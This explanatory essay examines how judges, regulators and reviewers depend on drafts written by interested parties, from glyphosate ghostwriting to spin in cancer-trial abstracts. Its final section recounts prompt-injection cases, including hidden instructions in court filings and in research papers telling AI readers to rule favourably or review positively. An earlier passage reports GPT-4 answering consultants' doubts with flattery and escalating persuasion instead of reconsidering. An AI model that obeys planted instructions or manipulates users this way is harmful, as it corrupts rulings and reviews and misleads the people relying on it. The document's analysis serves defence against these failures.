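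The journal's retraction notice is dated 28 November 2025, according to *Influential study on glyphosate safety retracted 25 years after publication*. Nestle (2026) writes that the grounds for retraction included uncertainty about which parts Monsanto employees wrote and possible undisclosed payments from the company to the named authors. The notice, as quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, also criticizes the authors for relying solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignoring other available long-term studies. The editors had lost confidence in the article's conclusions but had not found them false.

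Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction. The US Environmental Protection Agency has said that its updated glyphosate assessment will not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

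Hidden authorship is harmful because it makes one opinion look like several. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that a product is safe, then learns that a regulator and a team of academics both call it safe. If each is right 80% of the time and they work independently, the reader should become 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, sure. If the manufacturer wrote both assessments, and would have written them even if the product were unsafe, the reader should still be 50% sure.

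### Judges who sign the winner's draft

American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the findings of fact, which set out what the court believes happened and why. The best-known ruling on this practice is the US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A North Carolina city had hired a 24-year-old man as its recreation director over a 39-year-old woman with wider experience, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge found in her favour, gave the main reasons in a short memorandum, and asked her lawyer to expand on them. The lawyer's draft filled 24 pages of the appeal record, the city's objections 12, and the lawyer's reply 7. The judge then issued the final findings.

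An appeals court overturned the decision, partly because it distrusted findings written this way. The Supreme Court shared some of that distrust. It had criticised judges for adopting, word for word, findings written by the winning side, especially conclusions with no reference to the evidence. It also recognised that lawyers who know they have won may overreach and exaggerate.

Even so, it restored the trial judge's decision. It held that findings count as the court's own even if the judge adopts them verbatim, and that an appeals court may reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous". It also saw good evidence that the judge in this case had reached the conclusions independently. The memorandum had set the framework before the lawyer wrote anything, the city had answered the draft in detail, and the final findings differed considerably from the draft in organisation and content.

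Under the "clearly erroneous" standard, an appeals court must accept a trial judge's account of the evidence if it is plausible, even if the appeals court would have decided the case differently. The Supreme Court justified this by pointing to trial judges' experience in finding facts and the effort of doing their work twice. But if a judge signs the winning lawyer's draft without much thought, the lawyer's account gets the deference meant for the judge's expertise. A skilled lawyer can nearly always write a plausible account, so an appeal offers little protection against slanted drafting.

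Judges may also check a draft long after the hearing. Alexi's *Can a judge reverse a finding made by the successful litigant* reproduces part of a 1986 appeals decision about a judge who carefully corrected the winner's draft, but did so almost three years after hearing the case.

### Keeping the drafter from deciding

An interested party that both writes the draft and makes the decision can rule in its own favor. The procedures for glyphosate and for American trials both prevented this by giving the decision to someone else. But the person who can refuse a draft may never do so.

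A recent American case shows that an official's signature can be weak evidence of independent review. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale as grounds for cancelling more than 1,400 grants. In court, the government argued that the chatbot had only provided context. The court rejected this argument in May 2026 because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

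The ruling makes officials answerable for text they adopt, but only after the harm is done. A simpler safeguard is to show which text is borrowed before any harm occurs. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden recommend that regulators mark the applicant's words instead of their own, so that any unmarked sentence is the regulator's. A supervisor could then see at a glance when a chapter contained no judgment by the agency.

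### Recording a view before reading the draft

A regulator or judge who starts from a draft tends to ask whether anything in it is wrong, and a draft can pass that test more easily than the test of whether the evidence supports it. Writing may also change the writer's mind. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, some people who wrote with a biased assistant shifted their views towards the assistant's bias. A regulator or judge who records a view before reading the draft can compare the two.

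Forensic scientists use a version of this called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's fingerprint may find matching details in a smudged print from a crime scene, so the examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's. The examiner may revise the notes afterward but has to record what changed and when.

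A doctor who uses AI to help read scans can follow the same order. Suppose each scan needs a yes-or-no answer, the doctor alone is right about 80% of the time and the AI about 90%, and their errors are independent. If the doctor answers first, the two will disagree on 26% of scans, which can then get a closer look. Where they agree, they will be right about 97% of the time. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first and always goes along with it will be right 90% of the time, with no sign of which scans were misread.

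This benefit depends on what the decider does after a disagreement. A doctor who always keeps the first answer will be right only 80% of the time, which is worse than deferring to the AI. A disagreement should therefore prompt the decider to look again, and the first record should not be binding.

In *Anderson*, the judge's memorandum similarly let the Supreme Court see which conclusions predated the lawyer's draft. BfR could have done something similar by rating the published studies before opening the applicants' ratings. But most of the companies' own studies were unpublished, so an assessor who formed a view of them before seeing the applicants' ratings would still have depended on evidence the applicants supplied.

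### Asking someone other than the drafter

When a regulator or judge doubts a passage, the natural response is to ask its author about it. This gives the author a second chance to persuade, knowing exactly what the doubt is.

A study of Boston Consulting Group staff shows what can happen when a language model writes the text. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, focuses on 72 who tried to check the model's work. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

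When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. A conscientious reviewer should ask such questions, but here asking more of them produced more advocacy.

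Downes (2026) points out that the model dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and if it had none, defending a recommendation is not obviously a fault. The finding is about how the model replied, and does not show that consultants who took their questions elsewhere would have chosen a better brand. Still, the researchers' advice to check facts outside the conversation and have a separate system criticise the output is sensible whoever wrote the draft. A second copy of the same model would be a poor critic, since it may well make the same mistakes.

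Human institutions can send questions to people who have a reason to find faults. In *Anderson*, the judge gave the draft to the city, which had a strong incentive to attack it. Public consultation partly served this purpose for glyphosate. Only 27.2% of the text in BfR's chapters on published health studies was original, and most of that was added after the consultation.

### When there is no time to think first

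Officials use other people's drafts because they are short of time, and asking them to form their own view first seems to remove the time saved. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a comparison in which some measures against over-reliance on AI worked but slowed decisions.

The US Department of Transportation is under this pressure and plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, ProPublica revealed in January 2026. The department's top lawyer told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and one employee got the impression that staff would be left to proofread. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers.

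*DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July the department's deputy secretary was saying AI also helped it digest the tens of thousands of public comments that complex rules attract. If the same model drafts a rule and then summarises the objections to it, officials are in effect relying on that model to identify problems with its own draft. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

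Ascher warns in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that language models tend to give users the answers they want, so an official who wants a particular rule can get a case for it without openly asking. This can happen even though Gemini, unlike a pesticide company, has no product to sell. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts as well as the output. On the danger of delegating too much, he quotes the legal scholar Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." He also argues that agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly review, and should not use a model where checking its answer takes as much work as producing one. A lawyer can readily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits every relevant precedent.

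Judges and regulators who are short of time can partly solve the problem by recording only their main judgments before they read the interested party's draft. The judge in *Anderson* wrote a brief memorandum with the essential findings before seeing the lawyer's draft. A regulator could likewise write a page on the few questions that will decide the case, and leave the description of methods to the applicant.

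For a long list of smaller judgments, checking a sample may be enough. Suppose an applicant has slanted 15 of 58 study ratings, and an assessor picks 10 studies at random and rates them from the original papers before seeing the applicant's ratings. The sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one study with a slanted rating. If the applicant slanted only three, the chance falls to 44%, and those three may be the ones that matter most. The assessor should therefore also rate every study that could change the conclusion, and choose those studies without the applicant's help.

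## Trial abstracts rewritten to remove favourable framing

An assessor with no time to read a full study will probably read its abstract, a summary of about 250 words written by the study's authors. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the trial's results support. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on the subject. Five of the measurements it collected covered abstracts of randomised trials that had found no significant benefit on the primary outcome, and the share of those abstracts containing spin ranged from 40% to 68%.

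One remedy is to have somebody with no stake in the treatment rewrite the abstract before the decision-maker sees it. In a test on cancer specialists, this somewhat lowered the specialists' opinion of the treatments, but the rewriting changed much more than the tone.

### The experiment with cancer clinicians

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant difference on a primary outcome, yet every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. The researchers wrote a second version of each abstract without this spin. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the material in *Caught in the Web of Words* and add that the new versions stayed within 25 words of the original length. Both versions called the drugs "treatment A" and "comparator B" and left out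 authors, journals and titles, so that readers could not rely on reputation.

Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or without it, 150 to each group. All of them had published trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. The clinicians rated how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the average ratings as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35.

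That interval almost reaches zero, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. Both averages are well below the midpoint, so the spin made experts less sceptical but did not convince them. As a group, they rated the trials with spin as slightly less rigorous, so some may have sensed a problem. They were also keener to read the full paper, which would have helped if they had done so.

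Patients and carers seem easier to sway. In Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, they read news stories about drug studies. When the story covered a late-stage randomised trial, they rated the benefit at 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without it.

Journals already rely on peer reviewers and editors to catch favourable framing, or spin. Peer reviewers of 128 non-randomised treatment studies, published in BioMed Central journals between 2011 and 2013, found spin in 55% of the manuscripts. Authors deleted two thirds of the examples that reviewers pointed out. But in 76% of the reports, the reviewers missed spin in the abstract's conclusion, and in 15% they asked the authors to add some. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* summarises a randomised trial by Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021),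 in which an editorial intervention aimed at abstract conclusions had no significant effect.

### One abstract before and after

Yun and colleagues print one of the pairs in full. It describes a 2002 trial in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed. The median was 5.4 months on treatment A and 3.4 months on comparator B. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data therefore fit anything from a 26% lower rate of progression with treatment A to a 14% higher one.

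The abstract's conclusion is that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B". According to Chiu and colleagues, several reviews of trials with non-significant results found that the most common kind of spin was presenting two treatments as equally good after failing to show that one was better. To show that A is no worse than B, researchers must normally set a margin in advance for how much worse A could be and still pass. The abstract doesn't mention one.

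The rewriters changed the conclusion to say that treatment A was "not more effective". They also changed which results the abstract contained. They added two:

- The time until treatment failed was 4.6 months with A and 3.3 with B, with a hazard ratio of 0.96 and no significant difference.
- By the time of the analysis, 73 women on A (35.4%) and 65 on B (33.5%) had died.

To make room, they cut the share of patients who benefited clinically (42.2% with A and 36.1% with B, not a significant difference) and the median length of response (19.0 months with A and 10.8 months with B). The response lengths look impressive but cover only the 17.5% of each group who responded to treatment, about 36 women on A and 34 on B.

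The rewriters needed a fuller account of the trial because the original abstract omitted both the deaths and the time to treatment failure. An editor working only from the abstract could have toned down every phrase without learning that 138 women had died. The list of secondary outcomes also left out time to treatment failure, so a reader had no hint that it was missing.

The 0.71-point difference therefore combines the effects of new wording and new facts. The experiment cannot separate them, so it doesn't show that neutral language alone would have changed the clinicians' minds.

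The new version wasn't perfectly neutral either. "Not more effective" claims more than the data support, because failing to show that A is better doesn't show that it isn't. The rewriters also cut a result that leaned towards A, and they kept "Both treatments were well tolerated" without adding any count of side effects. A word limit forces even careful rewriters to choose what to leave out.

### Why paraphrase is not enough

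A paraphrase removes the author's tone but keeps the author's choice of facts, so rewording the seller's report of three passes in neutral terms would not reveal the other seven results.

A language model that rewrites an abstract may also add its own framing. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. In about 22% of cases, the summary's overall sentiment differed from the source's, as when a positive review became a neutral summary. Newer models probably do this less, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell when it has happened.

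Another limit of faithful paraphrase is that it can pass the paraphrasing model's preferences to a model trained on the text. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The effect was almost as large when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

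Unlike swaying a reader, this requires training a model on thousands of examples. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model teaching a copy of itself, and only two of the five animals they tried produced a strong effect. A person who reads a paraphrased report does not face this risk, but a company that paraphrases documents to make them safe for training should not assume the paraphrasing has worked.

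Unlike paraphrase, a template with compulsory fields addresses selective reporting. If the template has a field for deaths, an author who would rather not mention them must either give the number or leave the field visibly empty.

How much a reader can infer from an abstract that omits adverse events depends on how often authors with nothing to hide also omit them. Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, checked 160 abstracts for seven kinds of spin and found that 90% did not mention adverse events. Suppose that half of all treatments cause serious harm, that their abstracts never mention it, and that authors with nothing to hide omit adverse events 80% of the time. Then 90% of abstracts will omit them, and an omission should raise a reader's belief that the treatment is harmful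 only from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. If abstracts had a compulsory field for adverse events, and only 5% of authors with nothing to hide left it blank while harmful treatments' abstracts always did, a blank should raise that belief to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%.

### The same abstract as a template

The table below sorts the breast cancer abstract into fields. The middle column contains only content from the original abstract, and the right-hand column contains what the rewriters added.

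| Field | Original abstract | Added by the rewriters |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Time until the disease progressed | Nothing |
| Effect | Median 5.4 months with A, 3.4 with B; hazard ratio 0.92 | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14; not significant | Nothing |
| Other outcomes | Response rate 17.5% in both groups; clinical benefit 42.2% with A, 36.1% with B (not significant); responses 1.35 times as long with A (significant) | Time to treatment failure: 4.6 months with A, 3.3 with B; not significant |
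| Deaths | **Blank** | 73 of 206 with A, 65 of 194 with B |
| Other harms | **Blank** ("well tolerated", but no figures) | **Still blank** |
| Items not reported | Deaths and side effects; anything else is unknown without the trial's protocol | Side effects |

The template has no field for the phrase "at least as effective", so the phrase is dropped without anyone judging whether it was fair. The clinical benefit figures can stay because the template has a field for them and they appear next to a statement that they were not significant. A reader can also see that neither version gives figures for side effects, which is easy to miss in a paragraph that ends by calling both treatments well tolerated.

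But a template that took its list of outcomes from the abstract would have no row for time to treatment failure, because the abstract did not list it. The rows must come from somewhere else, such as the protocol or a public registry entry made before the trial began, which is another reason to register outcomes in advance. The people who will use the template should also write its standard fields, since an author who designs the form can leave out the awkward ones.

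Filling in such a template requires access to the full report and much of the reading that the abstract was supposed to save. The work makes most sense when many people rely on the same document, because one completed template serves them all. If a document has only one reader, that reader can save effort by requiring the author to complete the fields and then checking the few that matter most.

A good template cannot fix a trial's badly chosen outcomes. Tier and colleagues found that 49% of the abstracts they studied omitted a primary outcome, but more than a quarter of the trials had never named one. For those trials they counted every outcome as primary, which gave some trials 16 or more. No short summary could report that many, so a template must limit how many outcomes an author may call primary.

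### How language models read abstracts with spin

Many readers now ask a language model what an abstract means. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several trained on medical text, and asked them the questions the clinicians had answered. When the abstract contained spin, the models rated treatment A as 3.38 points more beneficial on average, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians, and every model's rating rose by more than the clinicians' did.

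Even the models that detected spin with more than 80% accuracy gave inflated ratings when asked about the treatment. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time.

The models also carried spin into their plain-language summaries. Yun and colleagues had them write summaries for a reader about ten years old, then had three models rate the treatment from those summaries alone. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. No patients took part, and the three rating models were susceptible to spin, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

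Some of this shift in ratings may be reasonable, because the two versions contain different facts. One pair concerned an add-on to a test for precancerous changes in the cervix. In the extract that Yun and colleagues print, the original reports a favourable result for women with mildly abnormal smears, while the rewritten version reports no significant difference across all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the original and 3 from the rewritten version. A careful human might also have given a higher rating without seeing the overall result.

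Yun and colleagues then tried three ways to reduce the gap. They also repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin.

| What the model received | Gap on the cancer abstracts | Gap on the other 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Its own earlier verdict on whether there was spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
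| The correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then rate | 1.14 | Between 1.05 and 1.99 |

Asking a model to look for spin before it answers takes little effort and is worth doing, but it worked less well on the second set. Supplying the correct verdict requires someone who already knows it. A smaller gap also doesn't prove better judgment, since a model that always answered 3 would have no gap.

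The starting gap may be smaller on the second set because GPT-4o apparently worked from the abstracts alone, so it could change the wording but could not restore missing results. If restored facts produced part of the gap on the cancer abstracts, the gap should be smaller here. However, the specialties and the rewriters also differed, and Yun and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to a model having done the rewriting.

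These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The nearest test of newer models is narrower. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked whether each trial had met its primary endpoint. The models were right 96% to 97% of the time. This does not show that they resist spin when asked for an overall opinion, and stronger models have since replaced them. But it suggests that a model can fill in a template well, because each field is a narrow question with a definite answer.

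An earlier experiment shows why the primary outcome should have a field of its own. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used the same 250 trials but at first showed the models only the conclusions. OpenAI's o1 mistook ten failed trials for successes, but classified them correctly once it had the full abstract. In six of the ten, the conclusion did not mention the primary endpoint. In two others, it named the better treatment without making clear that this was the control, which is confusing but would not mislead a specialist.

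Models can also help find information missing from abstracts. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 139 abstracts, using a widely recognised list of what a trial abstract should contain, and reports nearly 85% accuracy. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) used small open models to compare the outcome researchers declared with the one they reported. For example, researchers might declare that they will measure pain and knee movement but report only pain. Three models voting together were right 90% of the time, only 11 percentage points better than answering "different" every time. Larger models would probably do better.

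A correctly completed template can still contain false information. When Windisch and colleagues altered the abstracts to reverse the trial results, the models followed the altered text 96% to 99% of the time. A summariser should follow the text it is given, so somebody must check the important entries against a source outside the document.

### Limits on length and the number of claims

A template also shortens a document, and brevity may itself be a protection. The evidence comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. It covered 18,978 text conversations, mostly about policy questions. On those questions, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

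The researchers coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved attitudes 4.1 points further than they did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. An author may therefore gain by adding weak or false claims.

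Limiting the length of reports and applications looks sensible on this evidence, but the support is only indirect because the study examined conversations, in which the persuader can respond to each objection and the other person has to keep up. Someone reading a document can reread it, take notes or put it aside. Hackenburg and colleagues also limited speed and length together, so they cannot say which mattered more. With both limits, the AI still moved attitudes by nearly 10 points, compared with nearly 14 without them, so the limits removed only about 30% of the effect.

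It is also unclear why adding claims makes a case more persuasive. A limit on the number of claims protects people if they treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, but it discards some real evidence if each claim adds a little.

Limiting the number of claims in a document is more useful when someone intends to check them. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 12 claims and one claim in the document is false. If the document contains 37 claims and the reviewer picks 12 at random, the chance of finding the false one is 12/37, or about 32%. If the document is limited to 12 claims, the reviewer can check them all. The rule has to define what counts as one claim, or authors will pack several into a sentence.

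However, a limit can make selective reporting worse by giving authors an excuse to list only their best results. It should therefore apply only to arguments and commentary, so that the compulsory fields can be as long as the facts require.

### What a template leaves out

A template's designer decides in advance what matters, so some good arguments will fit none of its fields. The original abstract of the breast cancer trial included the claim that treatment A gave women another option once their disease had progressed on tamoxifen, a standard hormone drug. This may well matter to a doctor whose patient cannot tolerate comparator B, even if A is no better on average. The rewriters deleted the claim, and the template above has no field for it either.

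Templates also lose context. "Not significant" in a box can be read as "no benefit", even when the confidence interval includes a worthwhile one. Readers might not realise that a trial enrolled unusually ill patients, or that two outcomes measured nearly the same thing. A tidy layout can also make weak evidence look more rigorous than it is, especially to AI judges, which tend to favour well-formatted text.

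One free-text field of perhaps 100 words would recover some of this. It should come last, and readers should record their view of the other fields before reading it. An argument in it could prompt the decision-maker to ask for more evidence or add a field for every applicant, but it should never substitute for an answer missing from another field. The trial's investigators could use it to explain why a second drug would be useful, but they would still have to report the deaths.

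## Court filings and papers with hidden instructions for AI readers

A language model that fills in a template still reads the author's wording. Some authors have exploited this by including instructions to the model in the document, formatted so that people will not notice them but text-extraction software will pick them up. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) explains that this technique, known as prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

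In 2026, courts in Brazil and the United States caught people hiding instructions for AI readers in court filings. One court's software detected the hidden instruction, and the other court would have decided correctly even if nobody had noticed the one in its case.

### A labour claim in Parauapebas

A tractor driver on a farm in northern Brazil sued his employer for about R$842,500 in overtime and other pay. His lawyers' petition contained a hidden instruction telling any AI to contest the claim superficially and not challenge the documents. The labour court in Parauapebas uses Galileu, an AI system that helps judges and staff analyse filings and draft rulings, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA* reports that Galileu flagged the suspect text and blocked it. On 12 May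 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about US$16,000.

The judge concluded that the lawyers had wanted to mislead either the court's AI or the other side's. In O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, the lawyers reply that they were only trying to protect their client from AI, and that the instruction concerned the employer's defence, which a lawyer would write, not a judge. The wording fits this account, since contesting a claim is the defendant's job, but sabotaging an opponent's defence is a weak excuse. The employer never filed a defence, and the worker won part of his claim. The judge ruled that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it affected anything.

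It is unclear how much protection such screening gives. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, credits the discovery to the judge's examination of the file and adds that Brazilian courts rely mainly on human review, not automatic filters. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) lists later cases of hidden instructions in filings to the Supreme Court, the Superior Court of Justice and a labour court in São Paulo, but it covers only cases that were detected.

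### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed a motion for default judgment on 24 July 2026. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) describes how Judge Walter Spader, working through the case on paper, noticed odd stretches of white space in two filings. The white space contained hidden instructions for any AI model to agree with the filing and to treat an earlier ruling against Elliott as an error. The judge issued a warning on 31 July, but Elliott kept hiding text, this time jokes, up to the morning of the hearing on 4 August. Elliott said the instructions were an audit of whether the court used AI to read filings.

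The judge had denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He still sanctioned Elliott for the hidden text, on the principle that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote", a line from the decision quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). Elliott must now file everything on paper, but the case continues.

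Spotting the white space led to the sanction, but the ruling on the motion would have been safe anyway. A judge who reads a printed page and uses no AI will reach the same decision whether or not the file contains a hidden instruction. In Parauapebas, by contrast, the court's AI was safe only because the screening worked. Connecticut's courts will lose their protection if they start giving filings to AI, unless they find a way to keep it.

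The instruction might not have worked anyway. When 404 Media tested the motion on ChatGPT for its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the chatbot ruled against Elliott and, when asked, said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. But this was one test of a crude instruction, and larger tests on research papers had a different result.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

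In the summer of 2025, *Nikkei Asia* found hidden instructions such as "give only a positive review" in at least 17 preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. They evidently expected some reviewers to rely on a language model to review the papers.

The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, then used the same technique against reviewers. According to *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026), they hid an instruction in every submission telling language models to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. In tests before the deadline, models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 506 reviewers using language models after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers over the violations. They admitted that the trick is easy to get around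 once people know about it.

Finding a hidden instruction also does not show who put it there. NeurIPS, another AI conference, tried a similar trap in 2026. One reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but he withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A lawyer can likewise pass on a client's document without knowing that it contains a hidden instruction.

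### Why these were the easy cases

A hidden instruction in a court filing is a separate piece of text that serves no honest purpose, and deleting it leaves the argument intact. A reader can look for one by comparing the visible page with the text that software extracts from the file. But Smith (2026) reports in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* that suppliers of legal AI tools concede no system can certify that a document is free of such instructions.

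Flattering or selective text contains no separate hidden instruction. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from "implicit manipulation", in which authors shape a paper's text, structure or presentation to suit the known tendencies of AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) points out that such changes are visible, break no rules and may make a paper clearer, so no filter can separate the manipulative ones from good writing. Judges can't fine lawyers for writing well or leading with their strongest point, as they can for hiding an instruction.

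### AI judges that prefer formatted answers

Formatting alone can sway an AI judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. Each model's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the formatted version minus the share in which it preferred the plain one.

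| AI judge | Preference for formatting (0 = none, 1 = always) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

If a judge never declared a tie, a score of 0.76 would mean choosing the formatted answer 88% of the time.

To check whether formatted answers really are easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four model judges. With so few human judgments, the margin of error on the 57% is at least 12 points either way, so the gap between people and models is convincing for the judges near 97% but doubtful for the one at 73%. Newer models have replaced all five and may behave differently.

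Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped somewhat, reducing the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or making it uniform before they see the answers. Making it uniform is safer because it removes differences in formatting instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

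### When catching some authors is enough

Imperfect detection can still be useful. In *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, Gans (2025) models a journal whose authors can hide instructions in their papers and whose referees can hand their reviews to an AI. If AI reviews take little effort, referees may delegate everything, and if the reviews are also poor, the market collapses. A moderate chance of detection can prevent this. Only authors with weak papers then risk manipulation, so a hidden instruction becomes a sign of a weak paper. Referees respond by reading some papers themselves and leaving others to the AI.

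Suppose half of all papers are weak, every weak paper contains a hidden instruction, no good paper does, and the journal finds half of the instructions. If the journal finds an instruction, the paper is certainly weak. If it finds nothing, the chance that the paper is weak falls from one in two to one in three, or 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5). The journal therefore learns something about every paper, even though it misses half of the instructions.

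If the journal finds no instructions, it learns nothing and must treat every paper as having a 50% chance of being weak. Researchers with good papers also lose their reason not to hide instructions, so manipulation would no longer be a sign of weakness even if someone could see it. Flattering prose has much the same effect, because a detector would flag good and weak papers alike. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), another economic model of AI-assisted review, also relies on detection for its remedy and acknowledges that real detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers.

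Gans finds the benefit only where AI reviews are poor. Where they are moderately or very good, which is probably closer to the current situation, strong detection works better in the model because it lets referees safely leave everything to the AI. Strong detection is sensible for hidden instructions, but journals cannot apply it to flattering or selective text.

### Limiting what the machine reader does

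A court or journal can instead organize its work to limit what manipulation can affect, whether or not anyone notices it. Four rules provide most of this protection, and unlike a trap for reviewers, they still work when authors know about them.

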